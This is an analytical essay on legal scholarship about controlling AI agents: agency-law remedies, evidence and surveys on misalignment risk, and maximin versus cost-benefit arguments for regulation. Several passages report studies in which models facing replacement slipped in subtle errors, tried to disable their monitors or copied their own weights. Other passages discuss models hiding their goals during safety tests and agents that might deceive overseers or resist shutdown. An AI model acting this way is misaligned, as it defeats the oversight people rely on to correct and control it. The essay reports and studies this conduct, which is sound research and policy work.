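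The first is to give the agent an incentive. A company pays its chief executive partly in shares so that he gains when the shareholders gain. This assumes that he wants money, and an AI agent has no use for it. Designers could build a system that valued its own funds, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

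The reward that developers use in training is similar to an incentive, so the lesson about teachers' pay, which concerns how to design a reward, still applies. But developers, unlike employers, can't offer a bonus to someone who already has wants of his own.

Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many AI agents fail through incompetence, such as when a customer service agent misstates company policy in response to an unfamiliar question. That is true of many everyday failures, but it doesn't apply much to misalignment, where the worry is that a system will be good at pursuing the wrong goal.

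Kolt is also cautious about assuming that machines have no self-interest. Radin wrote in 2000 that a computer would not, outside science fiction, go off on "a frolic of its own", an old legal phrase for a worker who abandons his duties to please himself. Kolt reports limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue something like self-interest. If further research confirms this, AI agents will more closely resemble disloyal employees, but they won't necessarily fear dismissal or a fine.

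The second remedy is monitoring, which assumes that a supervisor can keep up. A shopkeeper can watch an assistant serve customers, but she can't follow an AI agent that changes thousands of prices a minute, especially if it runs in many copies. If she could check every decision herself, she would hardly need the agent. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they gave it the right purpose. Researchers are working on using other AI systems as monitors. Kolt considers this promising but perilous, since the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents, and people who trust the monitors may rely on the agents more.

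AI agents are in some respects easier to observe than people. They can keep automatic records of everything they do. Developers know what data they used in training, can read the intermediate reasoning that a system writes out before it acts, and can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. But research that Kolt cites has found that the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the decision. A user may therefore understand less about why an AI agent acted than about why an employee did, even with a better record of its actions. Agency law also requires an agent to tell the principal important facts that it knows or should know, and no one can yet say reliably what an AI system "knows".

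The third remedy is enforcement after something has gone wrong. A principal can dismiss the agent, a court can impose penalties, and other people can refuse to deal with the agent. Dismissal is the easiest of these to apply to AI, because an owner can usually switch a system off. Kolt notes that this may be very costly if a business depends on the system, and that a capable system might resist. Fines and prison deter only an agent that values money or freedom. Designing a system to value its freedom so that penalties deter it would also give it a reason to resist being switched off, which could make the most useful sanction harder to apply.

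Kolt's footnotes contain a partial answer to his argument. Lawrence Solum observed in 1992 that corporations raise a similar problem of punishment, and the law punishes them anyway. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that AI companies care a great deal about their reputations and could train their systems with reputation in mind. The threat would then deter the developer, who is human and can fear it. This seems right, but it means the law no longer deters the agent that causes the harm and instead relies on the developer being able to train the harmful behaviour out.

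### Replies, and the people outside the contract

A draft of *Governing AI Agents* was online from April 2024, so other scholars could respond well before the *Notre Dame Law Review* published it in August 2026. A reviewer of the February 2025 version on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, called it "a must-read conversation starter". The reviewer liked its examples of risk, which range from chatbots that invent answers to agents that behave unethically to reach their goals, and stressed that somebody will have to pay for the harm.

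An older dispute concerns whether agency law should apply to software at all. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. Kolt borrows ideas from agency law without claiming that courts should apply it to AI, so he doesn't challenge this view directly. Shawn Bayern thinks that applying it would complicate matters needlessly. Simon Chesterman objects that a principal is generally not liable for what an agent does outside its authority, so the doctrine doesn't help once a system acts outside its user's direction. Samir Chopra and Laurence White treat agency as a matter of degree, which suggests that the case for using the doctrine grows stronger as systems become more autonomous.

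Most of this dispute is about who should pay, and its outcome does not affect Kolt's account of why AI agents are hard to control. His own criticism of the principal-agent model matters more for alignment. The model measures success by what the principal values, so an agent that served a dishonest user perfectly would count as a success. An honest user's agent could also harm outsiders, for example by buying from a supplier that pollutes a river. Kolt therefore rejects "single-minded loyalty" to the user as the aim and wants agents to serve a wider range of interests.

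Agency law has some rules for divided loyalties. A trustee with several beneficiaries may have to treat them impartially, and an agent with several principals can ask them all for consent. Neither method works easily for a product with millions of users, let alone for everyone it affects. In Kolt's example, a buyer and a seller use AI agents to bargain over a price, and the same company built and runs both agents. The buyer's and seller's interests conflict, and the company may have interests of its own. Kolt leaves open whose interests the agents should serve.

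## How seriously do legal scholars take the risk of catastrophe?

Most of the harms in Kolt's article are ordinary in scale, such as a bad bargain or a polluted river. Other legal scholars argue that a system with the wrong goal could cause global damage, though they disagree about how likely that is.

Arbel and colleagues do not think a large calamity from AI is highly likely, and they think an existential catastrophe is even less likely. They don't estimate the probability of either, but they find enough theory and suggestive evidence to conclude that lawmakers must take both seriously.

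Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be misaligned "by default". They use AGI to mean AI that performs most or all tasks at least as well as humans and can act on its own. If they are right, a regulator who does nothing can expect misaligned AGI. This is a stronger premise than that of Arbel and colleagues, who treat misaligned AGI as one danger among many.

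### The evidence for misalignment by default

Salib and Goldstein argue that a dangerous system needs goals that conflict with people's, some ability to anticipate what others will do, and moderate power to act in the world. AI companies are deliberately building the last two, because customers will pay for systems that can plan and act. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether the systems' goals will conflict with people's.

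Developers instil goals only indirectly, through rewards in training, so a system may learn a different goal from the one they intended. Salib and Goldstein compare this to evolution, which rewarded only passing on genes but produced people who also want food and comfort for their own sake.

This can happen even when the reward is right. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a system to collect apples in a simple game while avoiding monsters. The system also learned to collect shields, because they protected it from the monsters. Nobody watching it at that stage could have seen anything wrong, but when the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Computer scientists call this goal misgeneralization.

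Salib and Goldstein also cite Google DeepMind's list of more than 80 documented alignment failures. The list shows that failures are varied and easy to find, but not how often training goes wrong, because nobody keeps a matching list of the systems that turned out as intended.

Evidence that AI systems can deceive people has improved since the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker. Arbel and colleagues mention a system trained to negotiate with people that learned to deceive them, though no one had designed it to. Salib and Goldstein describe two later studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the tools that monitored them, or copied what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server.

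These studies support instrumental convergence, because the models protected a goal by resisting replacement. They are weaker evidence about where harmful goals come from. *AI Rights for Human Safety* acknowledges in a footnote that the models in one of the studies schemed when doing so served "in-context objectives", meaning objectives that came from the situation the researchers set up.

Salib and Goldstein add that the heads of essentially all major AI companies accept misalignment as the default, but their footnote cites only two. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that developers are not very good at controlling even today's systems. Neither remark goes as far as the claim, because a system could turn out to be aligned even if developers had no reliable way to ensure it.

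The premise that AI systems will be misaligned is easier to defend in a modest form. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires a system to be only somewhat misaligned. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that no one ever fully specifies what they want, and if they are right, most systems will meet that condition. It is harder to show that a system would fight people over an imperfect goal.

### Warnings from scientists and company heads

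Arbel and colleagues admit that specific evidence of how a catastrophe would happen is limited. They compare the problem to playing a modern chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will win or draw against a human, but no one can predict its moves. The comparison explains why a warning might lack detail. But people trust the chess prediction because they have seen thousands of games, and there is no such record of AI catastrophes.

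They therefore give weight to warnings from people who understand the technology and have "much to lose". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, fits that description well because he left Google to speak freely about the danger. Altman fits it less well because he called advanced AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI.

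In 2023 Hinton, fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Salib and Goldstein write that experts largely agree the risks are "on par" with pandemics and nuclear war, but the signatories did not compare the size of the risks. Both articles name Yann LeCun, a pioneer who worked at Meta, as a prominent dissenter.

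Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports a warning from Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. By then others had given numerical estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave extinction a chance of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

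These figures cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so their average would mean little. People who expect a disaster are also more likely to announce their view than people who don't. Some colleagues disagree with them. *Inside the labs, the doom consensus cracks*, a newsletter by Linford (2026), cites a BBC report in which staff at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind called the extinction warnings vague.

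### What AI researchers say in surveys

A survey can also include researchers who would never issue a public warning. Both law review articles rely on a series of surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

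AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

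The gap between the median and the mean matters when lawyers report these results. If nine researchers answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. Salib and Goldstein write that "the average researcher" sees about a 19% chance of such an outcome from a loss of control over AI. That figure is the mean answer from the 2023 edition, and it is higher than what a typical researcher believed.

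Arbel and colleagues reported that more than half of researchers in the same edition gave a chance of 10% or more. The share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so their statement held only at the top of the range. The pooled answers from 2024 narrowly support it.

The respondents also selected themselves, since nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation after reading the questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. If other sceptics also declined, the results exaggerate the field's concern.

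But the survey could also understate researchers' estimates of the risk. Frontier AI companies publish less than they used to, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and some of the highest public estimates come from people at these companies. Katja Grace, who has led every edition of the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

People who are good at building AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two events sound almost the same, but the dates are 56 years apart. Estimates of extinction risk deserve at least as much caution, since no one can check them against past cases.

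Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0%, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the models are trained on human writing, which includes plenty of discussion of these surveys.

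Other studies use different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing others' reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* compares the Delphi study with an earlier forecasting tournament.

| Study | Who answered | Question | Result |
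|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, answers from 2024, in Portfolio | 1,580 published AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, with no time limit | Median of 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, in IDM | Participants in a forecasting tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction this century | About 3% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI experts | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |
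| A separate survey, in Portfolio | More than 4,000 AI researchers | Main concern about AI, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |

The Delphi result looks the most alarming, but it depends on a broad definition of catastrophe. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded the financial threshold, but vital institutions did not collapse. The researchers also warn against adding the 18 probabilities together, because the categories overlap.

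Public concern appears to have grown. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 9% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of extinction from AI within ten years. In September 2026, after several prominent warnings, about two-thirds of respondents to an American poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain.

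Arbel and colleagues conclude from the surveys of their time that concern about large-scale harm is "no longer a fringe position", and the newer figures support that. The figures do not show that misalignment is the default, because the researchers were not asked whether it is. They also do not show what a lawmaker should do about a risk that no one can measure.

### The sceptics' case

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, made the sceptical argument in *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017). He did not think AI threatened human existence in the foreseeable future, and he feared that talk of an AI apocalypse would take attention and money away from questions he wanted policymakers to deal with, such as unfair decisions, privacy, the use of force and the loss of jobs. His argument holds even if catastrophe is possible, provided that attention is limited and the evidence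 for other harms is better.

That evidence is certainly better, because it concerns harms that have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite work by Pauline Kim, a scholar of employment discrimination, on an algorithm that directed more health care resources to white patients than to Black patients with the same need. They also mention Amazon's hiring algorithm, which downgraded women.

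In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a capable AI system does not automatically acquire the power to cause a catastrophe. Companies and public bodies adopt new technology slowly, and they usually want to see it work in minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at the minor tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

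This is a strong reply to stories in which a foolish machine gains enormous power. It is weaker against a system that behaves differently when tested, and Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that models can hide their goals during safety evaluations. It also depends on people being patient, and the incidents of 2026, in which developers failed to contain AI agents, give some reason to doubt that they will be.

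### Does one worry crowd out the other?

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because it distracts from the risks AI poses today. Arbel and colleagues call this a false choice. They argue that a law requiring officials to examine AI systems before release could catch both discriminatory and dangerous systems. Lawmakers could later amend it instead of starting again, and fear of catastrophe might win it support from people who care little about privacy or discrimination.

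Their evidence is an analogy with climate change. They cite a study in which people who had experienced or recognised its immediate effects were more likely to change their minds about the problem as a whole. This suggests that present harms can make people take future ones seriously. The distraction argument is about the reverse effect, whether attention to future harms makes people take present ones less seriously.

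In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Their experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom were shown headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

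AI researchers also worry about both present harms and catastrophe. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In the Delphi study, the five risks that stayed above 10% with reasonable precautions included inequality and unemployment, which many people would call a present harm.

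So the distraction claim looks wrong about public opinion. But Calo was worried about policymakers, whose time and budgets are more limited than a survey respondent's capacity for concern. Arbel and colleagues give an example that supports his worry. They say that Altman acknowledged catastrophic risks while lobbying against many forms of meaningful regulation in the short term. This shows how a company might use the distant danger to distract legislators, but not that it worked. Arbel and colleagues also don't show that fear of catastrophe has helped to pass a law against discrimination.

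The two causes can also conflict over remedies. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some laws might deter open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, because regulators would struggle to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such restrictions because they concentrate power in a few companies. Someone who shares that concern could accept both dangers as real and still oppose such laws.

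### After the paperclip maximiser

Salib has revised the classic argument for catastrophe. He co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), whose title refers to a thought experiment by Bostrom. In one version, people ask a very powerful system to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it turns the whole solar system into equipment for checking.

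The classic argument treated an AI system's goal almost as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would allow humans to survive. The essay concedes that this does not describe large language models, which learn by imitating human writing and so tend to have roughly human goals. They have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers, meaning systems that pursue one quantity regardless of the consequences.

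The essay also accepts part of a critique by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought that calling existential catastrophe its default result was a great exaggeration. Another classic fear is that AI systems would keep building more powerful versions of themselves. Salib argued in 2024 that a rational system might hesitate to do so because it could not be sure that its successor would share its goals, a problem human developers also face.

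The essay still gives two grounds for concern. The first is that developers now train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien. Such training does less to keep a system close to human habits, so its goals may drift as well.

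The second ground is that human-like goals are not necessarily safe. People fight wars with each other over land and resources. AI systems that wanted resources of their own could come into conflict with people for similar reasons, and each side's behaviour would depend on what it expected the other to do.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein still use instrumental convergence and expect misalignment by default. But they also say that conflict could arise without misalignment, for example if two hostile groups each built an AI system that served them faithfully. This version of the argument is easier to believe because it doesn't require an AI system to have a bizarre goal. It also gives less reason to expect extinction, since people with conflicting interests trade far more often than they try to destroy each other. Building on that fact, Salib and Goldstein propose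 that the law let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that peaceful trade would be worth more to both sides than a fight.

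## Does an uncertain catastrophe justify precautionary regulation?

Before an American agency can issue a significant regulation, a White House office reviews the agency's estimate of the regulation's costs and benefits. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that this practice dates from 1981 and has a major weakness, because it requires officials to put a reasonably reliable probability on each harm and nobody can do that for some of the worst harms.

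Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for $1 million. River records show that a flood causing $10 million of damage comes about once every 50 years, so the barrier would save an average of $200,000 a year and pay for itself in five years. If there were no records and a flood might drown everyone in the town, the decision would depend on guesses about the probability of such a flood and the value of the whole town. Lawmakers are in roughly this second position with misaligned AI.

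Economists named Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and thinks nobody has a basis for choosing among these figures.

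AI researchers do choose when a survey asks them to, and some economists would say this settles the matter because people's choices always reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein responds that one could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave around cars and strangers, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds.

He accepts that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often give a range, which may be enough. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even at the low end. This method, called breakeven analysis, fails when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction.

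### Two rules and one example

Someone following the maximin rule chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Suppose a legislature can regulate AI or leave it alone, and AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous. The invented figures below show how well society does in each of the four cases.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 80 | 60 |
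| No regulation | 100 | −10,000 |

Maximin favors regulation because the worst outcome is 60 with regulation and −10,000 without it, whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a billion. Expected value, the usual rule in cost-benefit analysis, weights each outcome by its probability. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected value is 80 − 20p with regulation and 100 − 10,100p without it. Regulation is better when p is more than 20 ÷ 10,080, or about 0.2%. At 0.1%, no regulation is better, by 89.9 to 79.98. At 1%, regulation is better, by 79.8 to −1.

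Anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.2% can support regulation here without relying on maximin, and every figure on Sunstein's list is far above that. The two rules lead to different conclusions only if catastrophe is very unlikely or if nobody can estimate its probability even roughly. But the 0.2% threshold depends on the invented figures, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Maximin chooses | Expected value chooses regulation if the chance of danger is above |
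|---|---|---|
| None | Regulation | 0.2% |
| Disaster scores −1,000,000 | Regulation | 0.002% |
| Benign, unregulated AI scores 5,000 | Regulation | 33% |
| Regulation carries its own 1 in 1,000 chance of −12,000 | No regulation | 0.3% |

The second row shows why extreme outcomes are hard to handle in cost-benefit analysis. Nobody knows whether extinction should score −10,000 or −1,000,000, and the choice changes the threshold by a factor of 100. In the third row, regulation would make society lose an enormous benefit, perhaps cures for many diseases. That loss doesn't affect the result under maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes.

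In the last row, regulation could also lead to catastrophe, perhaps because careful developers slow down and a reckless foreign rival builds the dangerous system first. Expected value hardly changes, because the chance is small. The choice under maximin is reversed, and would be even if the chance were one in a billion. To defeat the maximin case for regulation, an opponent therefore only needs to think of a worse outcome than its supporters have.

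The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, tries to prevent this by limiting maximin to realistic threats. Sunstein points out in a footnote that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already assigned it some probability. Maximin is meant for cases where probabilities are unknown, yet with this limit people seem to need a rough probability before they can apply it.

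### Sunstein's conditions and Posner's arithmetic

Sunstein, whom lawyers often cite in favour of precaution, supports it only with heavy qualifications. In its simplest form, the precautionary principle is "better safe than sorry", applied to any hazard. In a 2005 book that Arbel and colleagues quote, he suggested replacing it with an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" that covers only potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Most hazards, such as a food additive with a known cancer rate, would fall outside it.

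Later, Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, set out when regulators might follow that rule. One version of the abstract calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. The version on the journal's website, in *Maximin*, says more mildly that it is not a good idea. Both list four situations in which it becomes attractive:

- The worst outcome is very bad and not improbable.
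- The worst outcome is highly improbable but so bad that preventing it may still pass a cost-benefit test.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
- The probabilities have "fat tails", meaning that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour prevention, so maximin adds little. In the other two, Sunstein sees a difficulty if prevention is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He adds that a new technology may also offer "miracles", the opposite of worst cases.

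The 2024 essay explains why the size of the lost gains matters so much. Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin was plausible under three conditions. The chooser can't assign probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky one. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or getting shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

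Sunstein replies that real precautions rarely require so little sacrifice. He writes that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A society that faced twenty uncertain catastrophes might spend everything it had on the first and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He also notes that earlier writers applied such arguments to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look badly out of date.

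Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither policy offers far larger gains, and following the rule doesn't sacrifice much. All three conditions hold in the original example, where regulation gives up 20 points to avoid a loss of 10,000, but they don't all hold if benign AI is worth 5,000. Yet he ends by calling strong protective measures reasonable against an unmeasurable catastrophe when it would be imprudent to wait for more information, and he names AI among the possible cases. He doesn't say which measures he means.

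*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) quotes Posner's view that the precautionary principle is too spongy to replace cost-benefit analysis. In his 2004 book, Posner suggested that when nobody knows the probability of a disaster, officials can work backwards from what the government spends to prevent it. If a government spends $1 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, it is behaving as if the annual chance were one in a million. Officials can then ask whether they believe that figure. The method doesn't tell them the true probability, but it can expose spending that makes sense only if the probability is implausibly low.

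Arbel and colleagues present Posner as a reluctant ally, quoting his advice to give "serious consideration" to more prevention of uncertain, large-scale catastrophes. Posner was writing about bioterrorism, though they reasonably say that his reasoning isn't specific to it. But one can seriously consider prevention without adopting maximin, and Posner's own method suggests he would have wanted to know the costs.

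### The case for regulating the technology

At a congressional hearing on AI, an IBM representative told Congress to regulate only the uses of AI, such as making credit decisions and screening job applicants. Arbel and colleagues call this approach myopic. They want systemic regulation, which covers AI as a technology from development onwards, and give four reasons for it.

Their first reason is that some risks exist wherever a system operates. A system that can infer the details of people's lives from their phone records threatens privacy whoever runs it. Second, they argue that one approval process would be cheaper than a separate law for every harm and would leave fewer gaps. Their third reason is that developers can't control what people do with a general-purpose system after its release. Finally, they expect systemic rules to catch harms that nobody has foreseen.

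The third reason looks the strongest, given how cheaply the MIT researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's model. The fourth is overstated, since an official can hardly test for a harm that no one has imagined. But an official with authority over development could stop a system that behaved strangely before anyone knew what harm it might do.

Arbel and colleagues would require companies to obtain a licence before developing a new AI system or applying one in a new context. Officials could examine the system's design, objectives, training and testing. In one of their examples, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward during training, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the text that people rated worst, which was sexually explicit. Arbel and colleagues think the law should treat this as a major accident. A law that regulated only the use of AI would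 not cover it, because nobody was using the system yet.

They would go further with AI systems that improve themselves, rewrite their own code or act with great autonomy, which they consider good candidates for prohibition. They don't want to ban AI research in general. They compare AI to nuclear power and research on deadly viruses, which are useful but which no country lets just anyone take up.

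Arbel and colleagues rest their case for regulating AI now on maximin. Sceptics say the risks are too uncertain to regulate, but the benefits are uncertain too, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour leaving AI unregulated. This reply is sound, but it doesn't show that the precautions would do more good than harm. Arbel and colleagues also offer four replies to people who stress AI's benefits.

They reply first that many of the benefits also bring harms. For instance, AI might create wealth by replacing workers, and so increase inequality. They add that regulation is not a total ban. Both points lower the estimate of what society would lose through caution, though a cure for a disease has no such obvious harm.

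The second reply is that avoiding extinction may be worth giving up even enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people would keep inventing things without highly capable AI. Arbel and colleagues cite Sunstein's work on maximin for this reply. In his abstract, however, Sunstein gives the loss of very large gains as a reason for caution about the rule, so his work supports them less firmly than the citation suggests.

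Their third reply is that if humanity needed powerful AI to deflect an asteroid or fight an exceptionally lethal pandemic, governments could relax the rules until the threat had passed. They acknowledge in a footnote that there might not be time to develop the AI, but answer that a small gain in readiness for uncertain threats can't justify having no regulation at all. This argument works against someone who opposes all regulation, but not against someone who wants lighter rules.

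Their last reply is an ethical one. They argue that people have a duty to preserve humanity, that its end would also make much past sacrifice pointless, and that future generations can always speed AI up if they judge it safe. This is the most persuasive of the four replies because a delay, unlike extinction, can be reversed. It offers less to people who are ill now and might die before a later generation decides to speed AI up.

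A licensing office can make mistakes, so a dangerous system could still get through and cause a catastrophe. Licensing therefore has the same worst outcome as no regulation, and maximin can't choose between them. The example left out this possibility by assuming that regulation always works when AI is dangerous. Only something closer to a ban could remove the worst outcome, and Arbel and colleagues reject a general ban. Licensing is easier to defend on the ground that it makes catastrophe less likely, which is an argument from expected value.

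### Preparing for black swans

Kolt reaches similar conclusions but relies less on a single rule. He takes the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for a surprising event that has extreme effects and seems predictable afterwards. Kolt's examples include the Covid-19 pandemic, although he notes in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling it one. Misaligned AI doesn't fit the definition neatly either, since people have been warning about it for decades, but Kolt's argument depends only on nobody being able to forecast when or how the harm would come.

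He proposes five principles for "algorithmic preparedness":

| Principle | What regulators would do |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | Aim to prevent large-scale harm before it happens |
| Diversification | Use several kinds of rule that are unlikely to fail together |
| Scalability | Use methods that can keep up with AI, including automated audits |
| Experimentation | Try new rules, test them and drop the ones that don't work |
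| Recalibrating risk | Give worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis |

As David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change. By the time people find out, they depend on it and changing it is expensive. Kolt wants officials to learn sooner by measuring the abilities of the latest systems, requiring developers to report on their own systems, and protecting or paying employees who disclose dangers.

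Kolt's example of an experiment is a scheme that pays members of the public to find flaws in high-risk AI systems. Officials would randomly assign people different rewards and see which reward produced the most useful reports. They would then plant flaws in several systems to see whether anyone found them. Trial and error could be a dangerous way to learn about catastrophes, and Kolt cites another scholar's doubt that randomised experiments would be feasible or ethical for them. But his scheme tests only how well officials find flaws, which they can learn without a catastrophe occurring.

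The fifth principle is milder than maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. It gives that outcome more weight, but the first table's −10,000 would still have to be weighed against the benefits of AI. Following Sunstein, Kolt treats maximin as a useful guide under Knightian uncertainty, but he rejects safety at all costs.

Also in 2024, Kolt supported a much stricter rule for one kind of system. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which he published in *Science* with Cohen, Bengio and other colleagues, concerns agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people can. If such an agent is built to maximise a reward that people can withhold, it could collect more in the long run by preventing them from withholding it. This gives it a reason to deceive them and escape their control. Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this behaviour in a sufficiently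 capable agent, so they propose that the law forbid developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them.

This proposal fits maximin better than licensing does, because it tries to remove an outcome altogether. It also responds to a problem any licensing office would face, which is that an agent may behave differently while being tested. Ofria's digital organisms passed his tests this way, and tests of a far more capable agent might be a poor basis for a licence.

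However, a ban would deprive people of something they value highly. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies build systems that can plan because customers will pay for them. Rawls's second condition therefore starts to fail. The law would also have to define "long-term" and "sufficiently capable", with thresholds low enough for the ban to come in time but high enough to allow useful assistants.

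### What precaution can cost

Kolt objects that a strict precautionary principle leaves out what people lose by not using a technology, and that regulation can itself do harm. Some pandemic lockdowns, for example, reduced people's access to health care, and burdensome rules on AI could slow down research into making it safer. If the principle forbids anything that might end badly, it forbids AI, a ban on AI, and every policy in between. Maximin, which selects the policy with the least bad worst case, avoids this paralysis because at least one policy always qualifies. But following it can mean choosing a policy because of a disaster that almost nobody expects.

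Precaution may also favour established companies. Suppose the tests and legal advice for a licence cost $20 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank couldn't afford to apply. Arbel and colleagues' proposals to limit open-source models and make developers pay for alignment research could increase the established companies' advantage. Kolt cites a study that found Europe's data protection law significantly reduced the number of apps in Google's store. That suggests compliance costs can reduce the number of products in a market, though it doesn't show that large companies gained.

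How much this matters depends on what needs a licence. Kolt also notes that only exceptionally well-funded companies can do frontier AI research, so a licence limited to frontier models would exclude few start-ups. Arbel and colleagues would also let the state require approval when a company applies AI in a new context, which many small companies do.

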